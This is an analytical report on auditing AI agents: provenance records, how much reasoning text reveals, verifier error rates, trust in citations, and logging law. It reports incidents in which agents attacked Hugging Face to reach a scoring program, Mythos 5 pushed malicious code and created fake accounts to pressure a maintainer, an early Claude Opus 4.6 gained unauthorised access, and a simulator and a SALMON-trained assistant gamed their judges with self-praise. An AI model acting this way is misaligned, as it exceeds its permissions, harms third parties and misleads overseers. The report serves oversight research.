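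For a sample of runs in which the agents wrote out their reasoning between calls, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgment, update or commitment. It then drew links between related steps, such as from a test to the hypothesis it addressed, and backed every label and link with a quotation from the trace. On 25 traces that people also labelled, the model agreed with them 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. The researchers searched the resulting graphs for good and bad patterns:

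| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| It obtained evidence and carried on without taking it up | 68% |
| It stated a hypothesis and did not test it | 53% |
| It revised a belief after contrary evidence | 26% |
| It tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

The third row illustrates what reasoning text adds to a trace. The calls show which tests the agent ran, but only the text shows which hypothesis it was considering. An auditor needs both to notice that a test is missing.

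The finding about ignored evidence is weaker, because it relies on what the agents didn't write. An agent may take in a result without commenting on it, especially when a routine step has worked. The pattern was in fact most common in tasks with a well-defined procedure, such as running a molecular simulation, where it appeared in 82% of traces, compared with 60% in tasks that required the agent to form and test hypotheses. Failing to update a belief isn't always a fault either, since the first hypothesis may have been right.

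The paper's title claims somewhat more than its method can show, because the coding describes how the agents organized their written reasoning, and they may have used evidence in ways the text doesn't reveal. The three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) are also well behind current models. Still, 60% is a high rate for tasks where a careful scientist would normally explain what each result meant.

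### Who gets to read the reasoning

A harness can store only the reasoning text that the model's provider returns. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) notes that some open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and the OLMo-Think family, expose their reasoning text. According to Davies and Bearman, developers of closed models have reason to withhold it because competitors could use it to train their own models and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer.

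Davies and Bearman want companies to give the raw, unsummarised text to qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators working inside the companies. Developers have already shared raw reasoning text with METR for a pilot risk assessment, under agreed terms, and Google DeepMind has said it may grant such access for specific purposes. These arrangements wouldn't help an ordinary customer who wants to check one answer. A customer who receives only a summary has to trust that it matches the original text, and that text may not match the model's computation.

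Even the raw text can be hard to follow. When OpenAI reported on a case of agent misbehaviour, it printed "plain-language interpretations" next to extracts from the agents' reasoning. Davies and Bearman presume it did this because readers would have struggled with the originals. An auditor who relies on such interpretations also has to check them against the original text.

### When a task needs written steps

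*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that reasoning text is worth reading even though this misses some misbehaviour, as does every other known method of overseeing AI systems. OpenAI has said that a monitor reading its agents' reasoning would probably have caught their attack on Hugging Face if the monitor had been running at the time.

Such a monitor doesn't need a complete account of the computation, as long as the agent writes something revealing. The same applies to provenance. If the Harnby agent had written that it already knew the density and only needed a page to cite, an auditor would have good reason to doubt the citation. The absence of such a remark would be much weaker evidence that the citation was honest.

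The best argument for trusting reasoning text applies to hard problems. A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. If a problem needs more than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text becomes part of the computation. The editing experiments fit this explanation fairly well. Khanzadeh's edits usually affected answers to mathematical questions but rarely answers to general-knowledge questions, which a model can answer from memory. In Somov and colleagues' study, the largest models mostly followed an edited checklist when grading, but not an edited list of values when they could work from the program itself.

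However, a model may need to write out its reasoning even when the words aren't informative. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found this in four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. Davies and Bearman describe two ways it could happen. The extra tokens may give the model room to compute while their content doesn't reflect the computation, or the model may encode information in its choice or order of words. A hint test wouldn't catch either. A tester can look for hidden information by paraphrasing the text and checking whether the model does worse, which would suggest that the exact wording mattered.

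Models also need written steps for fewer problems than before. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. A Chinese news report on the institute's tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), says models can now solve harder problems without writing out their working. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining and some changes in model architecture, and predicts that reasoning text will become less useful for monitoring as models grow more intelligent.

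Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented their lack of control as reassuring. By September, the company had reported that GPT-6 Astra had substantially more control than its predecessors. As Davies and Bearman point out, a model that can disguise its reasoning won't necessarily do so. Training may also restore some of the reasoning text's lost usefulness. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes a method that largely did so in models whose text had been deliberately degraded, and that made the text somewhat more useful in ordinary models.

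For now, an auditor should give reasoning text more weight when the task was hard for the model. The Harnby question takes two look-ups and one division. A current model can do that division without writing out the steps, so the text around the four calls is weak evidence of how it got 400.

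## What happens when people or models over-trust provenance records?

In their appendix, Yu and colleagues name two risks of provenance records like TRACER's. People may trust the records too much when the verifier makes mistakes, and someone may use generated provenance to give a plausible but misleading explanation. These risks need different remedies, because a better check would reject the bad links that make over-trust a problem but would not stop a misleading explanation made entirely of good links.

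### How citations affect trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each participant saw answers with no citations, one citation or five. Some got links that a Google search had found for the answer, and others got random links from earlier questions. Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five.

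The website added these links after the model had finished writing, so none of them helped produce the answers. The relevant links may still have supported the answers, but the extra trust can't have reflected any use of sources by the model.

According to the paper's abstract, even random citations raised trust, but the evidence for this is thin. In the statistical model, including citations added 0.394 points and making them random subtracted 0.268, which leaves a gain of about 0.13. The ratings varied so much that this gain could easily be due to chance. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

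Participants could see a link's address by hovering over it, but they did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). Answers with random citations that people had checked got an average rating of 7.55, no better than answers without citations. A quick look may have been enough to remove the undeserved trust, but people who already doubted an answer may also have been more likely to check its citations.

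A much larger experiment gives better evidence that broken or invented references raise trust in an answer, and willingness to share it, as much as valid ones do. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) showed AI-generated search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 Americans and randomly assigned some of them to see reference links. The links also led people to click more and spend longer on the results, so references can encourage checking as well as trust. But the effect on trust was clear for only three of the nine topics, so it may not apply to every kind of question.

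When choosing between two answers, people also seem to prefer the one with more citations. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes for *Search Arena* from users comparing answers from two anonymous search models. For around 800 conversations, a language model judged whether each cited page supported its claim, was irrelevant or contradicted it. In a statistical model of the votes, supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so users rewarded both almost equally. Contradicting citations had no clear effect.

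This result is only a correlation, and some of the "irrelevant" pages were on related topics, so users may have valued them as further reading. Still, training a model on such votes would reward it almost as much for adding irrelevant citations as for adding supporting ones.

### Keeping the raw trace

Yu and colleagues recommend keeping the original trace so that people can audit the provenance record against it. Auditors need the trace, but keeping it doesn't ensure that anyone reads it or notices errors in the record. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers rarely watched their agents' action logs or reasoning text and relied mostly on reviewing the finished output.

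*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when people do review a trace. In the first of its three small studies, twelve employees of a technology company used an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The person and agent together got this wrong in ten of twelve attempts, even though the interface displayed every action, with summaries and screenshots. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, though the browser showed only two.

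The researchers then tried three shorter presentations of a finished run. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, more with a version that had citations, and the most with a summary that set out the task's requirements. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. An outline of sensible steps can therefore hide a mistake in carrying out one of them.

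In the last study, a new interface helped twelve people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, their confidence that the agent was right was 0.85 standard deviations higher than that of people using the old interface. The size of this effect is uncertain with so few participants, but the result suggests that a clearer trace can make readers more confident in their mistakes without reducing how many they make.

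People catch failures much more reliably when they are obvious. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. They readily caught faults that made a check fail, but often missed silent ones while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the fault but misinterpreted it. This suggests that software should point reviewers to likely problems, which means relying on a verifier to find them.

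### What a verifier's approval is worth

Suppose a verifier passes 7% of unsupported claims and 90% of supported ones, which is close to the performance of the conflict-aware guard that Hu and colleagues built for their receipts. It might seem that 7% of the claims it passes are unsupported, but the true share depends on how many unsupported claims the agent makes. If b is the share of all claims that are unsupported, then

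share of passed claims that are unsupported = 0.07b / (0.07b + 0.90(1 − b)).

For 1,000 claims, this gives:

| | 10% of claims unsupported | 40% of claims unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims that pass | 7 of 100 | 28 of 400 |
| Supported claims that pass | 810 of 900 | 540 of 600 |
| Passed claims that are unsupported | 7 of 817 (0.9%) | 28 of 568 (4.9%) |
| Rejected claims that are supported | 90 of 183 (49%) | 60 of 432 (14%) |
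| Chance that a report with 20 passed claims has at least one unsupported | 16% | 64% |

The same verifier's approval is over five times more likely to be wrong for the less careful agent. A reader of a long report from that agent can expect at least one unsupported claim, even if the verifier approved every claim. The last row assumes the errors are independent. For the more careful agent, approval is quite reliable, but about half of the verifier's warnings are false alarms. People who keep seeing false alarms may start to ignore the verifier's warnings.

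Few users know the rate of unsupported claims for their own agent and task. Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of coding agents' work reports, but this is a share of reports rather than claims, so it can't be used as b.

Publishing a verifier's error rates is therefore a useful remedy if the publisher gives both rates and describes the test claims. Even then, the rates may not hold for other kinds of error. In Jeffries' experiment, when misleading tool output hid part of the evidence, the verifiers accepted every false answer about the scope or completeness of a search. If a verifier passed all unsupported claims and 90% of supported ones, and 10% of an agent's claims were unsupported, about 11% of the claims that passed would be unsupported. An approved claim would then be slightly more likely to be unsupported than an unchecked one.

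Readers may also respond poorly to accurate warnings. In another part of their experiment, Li and Aral highlighted text in which the model had low confidence. This lowered trust in the answer, even when they also highlighted high-confidence text. Showing error rates beside a provenance record might similarly make people distrust the good links along with the bad.

### When the verifier also trains the agent

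These calculations treat the verifier's error rates as fixed, but those rates can change if developers train the agent on the verifier's verdicts, as TRACER does with its traceability reward. Training favours whatever the verifier passes, including both well-supported claims and unsupported ones it fails to catch.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes this problem in the training of a simulator, a language model that predicts what a tool or computer would return after an agent's action. Agents can practise in the simulator instead of a real environment. During training, a judge model scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality.

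The simulator learned to raise its scores by adding reassuring phrases to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and by repeating key terms from the judge's instructions. These additions did not make the predictions more accurate. The team's account gives no figure for how often this happened.

False assurances of this kind are a particular problem for provenance because, in the simulator, they become part of the observation that an agent reads. If the agent reports success and quotes the assurance, the link passes all three of TRACER's checks, because the observation does contain those words.

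An invented example shows how training can improve an agent and still make the verifier's approval less reliable:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that are unsupported | 40% | 20% |
| Unsupported claims that pass | 7% | 70% |
| Supported claims that pass | 90% | 98% |
| All claims that pass | 57% | 92% |
| Passed claims that are unsupported | 4.9% | 15% |

The agent makes half as many unsupported claims, and its pass rate rises from 57% to 92%. But a claim that passes is now three times as likely to be unsupported, because the agent has learned to write unsupported claims that the verifier accepts. A developer who saw only the pass rate would overestimate the improvement, and a reader who relied on the old 7% error rate for passed claims would trust them too much.

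Training could instead make passed claims more reliable, if it only removed the errors that the verifier catches. To find out, someone has to measure the error rates again after training, using people or another verifier that played no part in it. TRACER's results are mildly reassuring, because reinforcement learning also brought the agent's records closer to the reference records, although models had written those too.

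Yang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an AI assistant trained with a method called SALMON added statements that its own answers were helpful or perfect. But they also cite tests in which fixed, persuasive responses with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons against GPT-4. The danger therefore depends on the judge, since some are hard to fool with praise alone.

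The Qwen team made three changes to stop the simulator from gaming its judge. They based a tenth of the reward on programs that check whether a prediction is right, which reassuring phrases can't influence. They told the judge to require an exact match wherever the correct output was fully determined. They also extracted the final prediction before scoring it, so the judge never saw praise in the simulator's reasoning. The same approach would protect only part of a provenance record. A verifier is easiest to fool about whether a paraphrase or an inference is justified, and a program usually can't decide that.

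A second verifier is a further safeguard if its mistakes are unrelated to the first's. If each passes 7% of unsupported claims, both will pass only about 0.5% of them. If they make the same mistakes, the second adds nothing. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence, since Jeffries' verifiers all accepted the same false answers when they were given the same misleading output. Giving the second verifier other evidence, such as access to the database itself, probably matters more.

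The failures studied in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) show that a verifier may need several kinds of evidence. In 44 runs, a verifier approved something it should have rejected. The original error was a wrong decision in 16 runs, a fabrication in another 16, and a corrupted handoff, a misread observation or a faulty brief in the rest. Some of these errors called for checking where a fact came from, and others for checking the state of the environment or whether the agent was doing the right task. A verifier that only compares claims with their citations would have missed many of them.

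### How true links can mislead

Someone can also deliberately choose an explanation that misleads people. Research on this began with models that make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or bail. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, considered a company that uses an unfair model and fears an audit. They defined fairwashing as promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values, and showed how the company could do it.

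Their program, LaundryML, searches for short lists of if-then rules that imitate the model's decisions while appearing fairer. It looks for lists with a low value of

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λK,

where disagreement is how often the rules and the model decide differently, unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, and K is the number of rules. Raising β makes fairness count for more, and raising λ favours shorter lists. The program produces many candidates, and the company shows the auditor whichever looks best. On data about incomes and reoffending, it found rules that closely matched an unfair model but looked considerably fairer.

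*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, a follow-up by Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), found that such explanations also fit decisions about people outside the group they were built to explain. An auditor therefore can't expect to expose fairwashing just by testing the rules on new cases.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether explanations like these would fool people with legal training. They built a model that predicted whether a defendant was too risky to release on bail, and made it use race and gender. They then wrote three explanations of it, each of which matched at least 97% of its decisions. They showed 41 law students either the model itself or one of the explanations and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

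| What the student saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender and the defendant's record | 10% |
| An explanation without race, gender or the relevant parts of the record | 70% |
| An explanation with the defendant's record but not race or gender | 88% |

The students wanted a model to consider two relevant parts of the record, earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court, but this model ignored both. The misleading explanations could match its decisions so well because other facts about a defendant are correlated with race and gender and can stand in for them. Each group had only about ten students, but the differences are very large. Telling the students beforehand that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes did not prevent the effect.

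A provenance record can mislead in a similar way without containing anything false. Suppose the council's page in the Harnby run had loaded and given a current estimate of 15,500 residents, or 500 per square kilometre. The agent could still answer that Harnby has about 400 residents per square kilometre and cite the census figure, the area and the calculation. TRACER's verifier should pass the whole record, because every cited call exists, every quotation is genuine and every relation holds. The reader would not learn about the higher estimate, because the verifier checks only the evidence the agent cites.

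The agent might have left out the estimate because it honestly judged the census more reliable, which would be reasonable if the answer explained the choice. The provenance record looks the same whether the agent considered and rejected the estimate, overlooked it, or left it out to make the answer look more certain.

TRACER's rewards only partly discourage such omissions. Leaving out the council's page lowers the citation-efficiency reward, since the agent made a call that it didn't cite. The agent could recover that reward by adding a sentence with a valid link about the higher estimate. But it would score just as well if it had never opened the page, so it has no incentive to look for evidence against its answer.

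An obvious remedy is to show contrary evidence next to the evidence that the agent cites, and such evidence often exists. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 72% of failed runs contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A program that searched the raw trace for conflicts could have shown a person some of this evidence. This is another good reason to keep the trace, since the provenance record leaves out whatever the agent did not cite.

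Lakkaraju and Bastani found some evidence that seeing more than one explanation of a model can reduce over-trust. When six other law students could explore different explanations of the bail model, including how it treated defendants of different races, only one said they would trust it. Six people are too few to establish how well this works, and the students had a tool designed for exploring a model this way.

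Showing contrary evidence also has limits. The 72% figure covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often a search for conflicts would raise false alarms in successful ones. Someone also has to decide what counts as a conflict. A census figure and a later estimate can both be right, and a program that flagged every such pair would overwhelm the reader with warnings. If a model decides which conflicts to show, it becomes another verifier with its own error rates.

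A trace also contains only the evidence that the agent found. If the agent never opened the council's page, the higher estimate won't be in the trace. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recommend helping users review sources the agent did not investigate and information it looked for but could not find. An interface can list failed searches and unopened results from the trace, but someone has to search independently to find sources that never appeared in it.

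## What do accountability and the law require of agent records?

Suppose Harnby's council uses an agent to screen applications for housing benefit. The agent reads an applicant's documents and reports that her savings are over the limit, and a clerk turns her down. She objects that the agent counted her mother's account as hers. The council now has to account for a decision as well as check a claim, and that takes several kinds of record:

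| Question | Record that helps to answer it | In the benefit case |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the action? | Instructions, permissions and approvals, with the times they changed | Could the agent open bank records, and did the clerk have to check its finding? |
| What did the agent do? | A log of executed calls, compared with the systems they affected | Which accounts did it open? |
| On what evidence? | The text the agent received, linked to each claim | Which statement shows the savings, and whose account is it? |
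| Why? | Reruns with changed facts, with reasoning text as weaker evidence | Would the finding change without the mother's account? |
| Who answers for it? | Contracts, job descriptions and the law | Is the council, the clerk or the supplier at fault? |

A complete trace would show which accounts the agent opened, but not whether the council had allowed it to open them. It also could not establish who is accountable for the mistake. It might show that the clerk approved the finding after four seconds, but somebody would still have to decide whether the clerk's job required a longer review.

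### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act's main logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists many of these by use, including recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. If Harnby is in the EU, the council's agent would probably count as high-risk, but an agent that only looks up population densities would not.

Four articles matter most for agent records. A "provider" is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and a "deployer" is the organisation that uses it.

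| Article | Who has the duty | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, normally at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, and keep the logs under its own control for the same minimum period |
| 86 | Deployer | On request, explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision to a person whom it seriously affects |

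The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties, including the first three in the table. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, so people probably can't make much use of it until the classification rules apply.

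Article 12 requires the log to record events that help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and that help the provider and deployer monitor it in use. The article doesn't mention claims, sources or tool results. A log that shows only that the agent opened two files at 10:02 might still fall short for the council, because nobody could learn from it that the agent confuses account holders. That argument relies on the article's purpose, though, and a supplier could dispute it.

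The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Logs of such use must include the time of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A match is a kind of claim, and the input image is part of the evidence for it. The Act therefore requires something close to claim-level evidence for this one sensitive use, but not in its general rule.

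Article 86 comes closest to helping the benefit applicant, because it would require the council to explain the main elements of its decision clearly and meaningfully. The explanation could hardly omit her savings, but the article doesn't expressly entitle her to see the bank statement or the passage the agent relied on.

A ruling on a similar right in data protection law suggests that courts may expect more than a plausible explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a customer was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. An explanation written afterwards that didn't match the real procedure would fail this standard. But the right covers automated decisions, so the council could argue that it doesn't apply when a clerk decides.

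So none of the four articles expressly requires a link between each claim and its evidence. A deployer may need such links to give a good explanation, but it could comply with the logging articles without them.

### Agent output as evidence in American courts

The US federal judiciary has considered a rule for machine-generated evidence, proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707. It would apply when a party offers a machine's output without an expert witness, and the output is of a kind that would normally need one. The output would have to meet the same standard as expert testimony, which requires sufficient facts or data and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments.

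Rule 707 is not in force. The judiciary published it for comment in August 2025 and closed the comment period in February 2026. The responsible committee could then revise or abandon it. A new rule also needs approval from the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress can block it. On the usual timetable, it could not take effect before December 2027.

A claim-level record could help a party show that an agent's conclusion rested on sufficient facts. But the proposal doesn't prescribe any form of record, and a party might instead rely on tests of the system's general accuracy. Such tests would be weak evidence of whether the agent had confused two account holders in a particular case.

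Existing rules address whether a trace is authentic. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 902(14), a qualified person can certify a copy of electronic data, typically by showing that its hash matches the original's. This shows that the copy is unaltered, but not that its entries are true. The hearsay rule is a less likely obstacle, even though traces that only their writer vouches for have been called hearsay. The federal rules limit hearsay to statements made by people, so entries a program generates automatically usually aren't hearsay, though an email quoted in the log may be.

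### Two drafts for a common format

Neither the AI Act nor the rules of evidence specify what an agent's log should look like. Two proposals from 2026 are attempts to fill this gap. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Drafts are not standards themselves. They lapse after six months at most, and the IETF considers it inappropriate to cite them as anything but "work in progress."

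Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, concentrate on authority. They propose four types of record:

| Record | Contents | In the benefit case |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals and refusals | The clerk's request and approval |
| Action | What the agent did, noted where it took effect | The bank's note that the agent opened an account |
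| Delegation | Who passed authority to whom, and with what limits | The agent has a second agent read the statements |
| Authorisation transition | Each change in what the agent may do | The clerk extends access from one account to two |

Each party writes its own record, and a shared identifier connects them. The bank's record therefore contains the request as the bank received it, whatever the agent reported. If the authorisation records are in order, an auditor can reconstruct what the agent was allowed to do at any moment. An auditor often can't do this from an ordinary trace, because permissions may change outside the harness.

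An action record also links to the interaction that led to it. This link shows which request the action belongs to, but not which evidence supported it. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the design doesn't cover cases where a service refuses to keep records or all the parties collude. Their May 2026 draft was due to expire on 19 November.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies the individual record in more detail. Every entry must include the agent's identity and version, the type of action, its outcome and a hash of the previous entry. It must also record whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. In high-risk systems, any action that changes something outside the agent needs one entry for the authorisation and another for the result. These entries could help show that a check came before a payment. But the software itself records the order, and an independent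 timestamp is optional, so a false record could go unnoticed.

Sharif's draft format forbids storing the raw input or output in the audit record. The record holds hashes of the tool's arguments, its response and, optionally, the agent's reasoning. If the council had kept the bank statement elsewhere, an auditor could use the hash to confirm that it was the one the agent received. Without that copy, the auditor would have only a 64-character hash and couldn't tell whose account the statement described. The draft allows a separate store for the raw data but does not require one, so a log can conform fully and still not show whether the tool's response supported the agent's answer.

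The draft is also an unreliable guide to the AI Act. It dates from 19 August 2026 but still gives 2 August 2026 as the date of full application, and it attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12 instead of Articles 19 and 26.

### Inferring motive from a large archive

Investigators of a serious incident may receive far more than the records described in either draft. For its August 2026 report on the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, METR had about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning text and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Two METR staff members and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI and spoke in depth with nine of its researchers.

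The agents' lack of permission was fairly easy to establish. Their instructions limited them to one method of solving each task, and many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. However, agents also assigned work to each other. One OpenAI researcher noted that they had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have taken these assignments as instructions. A delegation record could show who sent an assignment, but someone would still have to determine whether the sender had the authority to give it.

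To find out why agents joined the attack, the investigators had other AI agents read the transcripts of 100 that joined during the busiest hour. These readers labelled every motive they found, and an agent could have several:

| Motive found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about, or access to, the program that scored their test | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
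| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the readers had to choose one main motive, they chose the scoring program for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR warns that these two motives are hard to separate, since an agent might want another's records to learn about the scoring. It also didn't have time to inspect the labels in detail.

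The near-unanimous first row is good evidence of what the agents wrote about, but weaker evidence of what caused them to act, given the limits of reasoning text. To test the cause directly, the investigators would have had to put the same model in the same situation with no chance of learning about the scoring. They couldn't do this with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

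METR also acknowledges that people could read little of the archive. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the AI readers produced over a thousand pages of analysis. One AI reader left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's malicious change to a Hugging Face project without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators can't rule out that a reader deliberately misled them. They consider their findings less certain than those from simpler incidents that people can examine by hand.

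The inquiry left the question of responsibility open. Its agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of the company's own investigation, and how training had produced the behaviour. METR wants future investigations to trace such behaviour to its causes in training. The technology news site The Decoder reports that METR expects this could take weeks or months.

### Replaying a scenario with changed facts

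The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) could run the kind of test that METR could not. In July 2026 it was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the test's scope in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

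The records established these actions but not what the model believed. It often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated. It may have believed this, which would have been a dangerous mistake about its situation, or it may have used the idea as an excuse and would have attacked anyway. In August, UK AISI called the evidence mixed and said it could not yet be certain to what extent the model thought it was in a fictional test.

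Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, therefore rebuilt the situation as a simulation and varied it. In one variation, they told the model that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. This should have made attacks rarer if the model attacked because it thought he was simulated, but it did not (UK AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026). The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that attacking would harm real people.

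This applies the replacement test from research on citations to a belief instead of a search result. The attacks didn't depend on what the model had been told about the maintainer, which counts against the innocent explanation. But the test has the same weakness as other null results. The replays really were simulations, and the model may not have believed the statement that the person was real. The model's answer to a direct question also doesn't show what it considered during an attack.

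Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model's reasons for thinking the people were simulated were invalid, and saw similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model writes that nothing is real. That rule seems sensible for an inquiry too, because otherwise a model could excuse almost any action in a test by writing that the situation wasn't real.

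### What fuller records cost

Both investigations relied on records that most organisations would hesitate to keep. The first reason is privacy. To settle the benefit case, the council has to keep a bank statement belonging to the applicant's mother, who is not an applicant herself. Kuehlewind and Birkholz point out that even a record without content reveals that an interaction took place, and that an identifier shared among services lets people track a user across them. They suggest using a different identifier for each service where possible, and encrypting sensitive parts of the record so that only a chosen auditor can read them. Wang and colleagues list privacy-aware auditing among the field's open problems.

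Hashing does not protect data that is easy to guess. If a hash covers only the applicant's savings in whole euros, a computer can hash every amount up to €100,000 in well under a second and see which one matches. Mixing a secret random value into each hash would prevent this. Without that value, Sharif's statement that nobody can recover the original data from a hash is true of a long, unpredictable document but not of a savings figure.

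Deleting an entry to honor a person's right to have their data erased also breaks the hash chain. Sharif proposes replacing the entry with a "tombstone" that keeps the original hash and gives the reason for deletion, so the rest of the chain can still be checked. However, an operator could remove an embarrassing entry in the same way and give privacy as the reason, so someone independent should approve deletions.

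Storing text is cheap compared with reading it. If each of METR's 1,300 transcripts had five million tokens, at roughly four characters per token, the set would take up about 26 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. To read the transcripts, the investigators used around $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which the company provided free.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty extracts of raw reasoning, so the public report paraphrases many others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise, but readers can't check the paraphrases against the originals. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court required a company that claims trade secrecy to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. A similar arrangement would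 suit agent records, since an auditor could examine the originals without making them public.

Finally, people may never read the logs they keep. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a security test in January 2026. Anthropic had the transcript but didn't find the incident until August. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the set that contained it. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic found the four incidents it already knew about and no others as serious.

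The delay also shows that the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs can be too short. The minimum didn't apply to these tests, but a company that deleted its logs after six months would have lost this one before anyone looked at it.

### How much the law should demand

There is a good case for keeping general logging duties modest. A log of calls, times, permissions, approvals and errors takes few resources to keep and exposes less private data than full transcripts. Investigators can often use it to establish who authorised an action and what the agent did, especially if the affected systems keep their own records. Even well-equipped investigators can lack this basic information. OpenAI's transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

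Requiring every agent to keep evidence for each claim would be excessive. An agent that books restaurants would end up storing private messages as evidence for statements nobody disputes. Companies might also meet the requirement by having a model write plausible citations afterwards, which would not improve the answers.

The benefit decision is different, because the applicant can't contest it properly without knowing which account the agent counted. The evidence may also be impossible to recover later, since web pages change and companies retire models.

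For decisions like this, the law should require agent records to link each fact that determined the outcome to the source passage that supports it. In the applicant's case, that might be one line of a bank statement and the name of the account holder. The clerk could check both before rejecting her, when the record would be most useful.

The council should also keep the other documents the agent opened until the time for appeal has passed, because one that the agent didn't cite may prove its answer wrong. The council needn't test every application for causal dependence. If it keeps the inputs and can still use the same version of the model, it can rerun the disputed cases without the mother's account.
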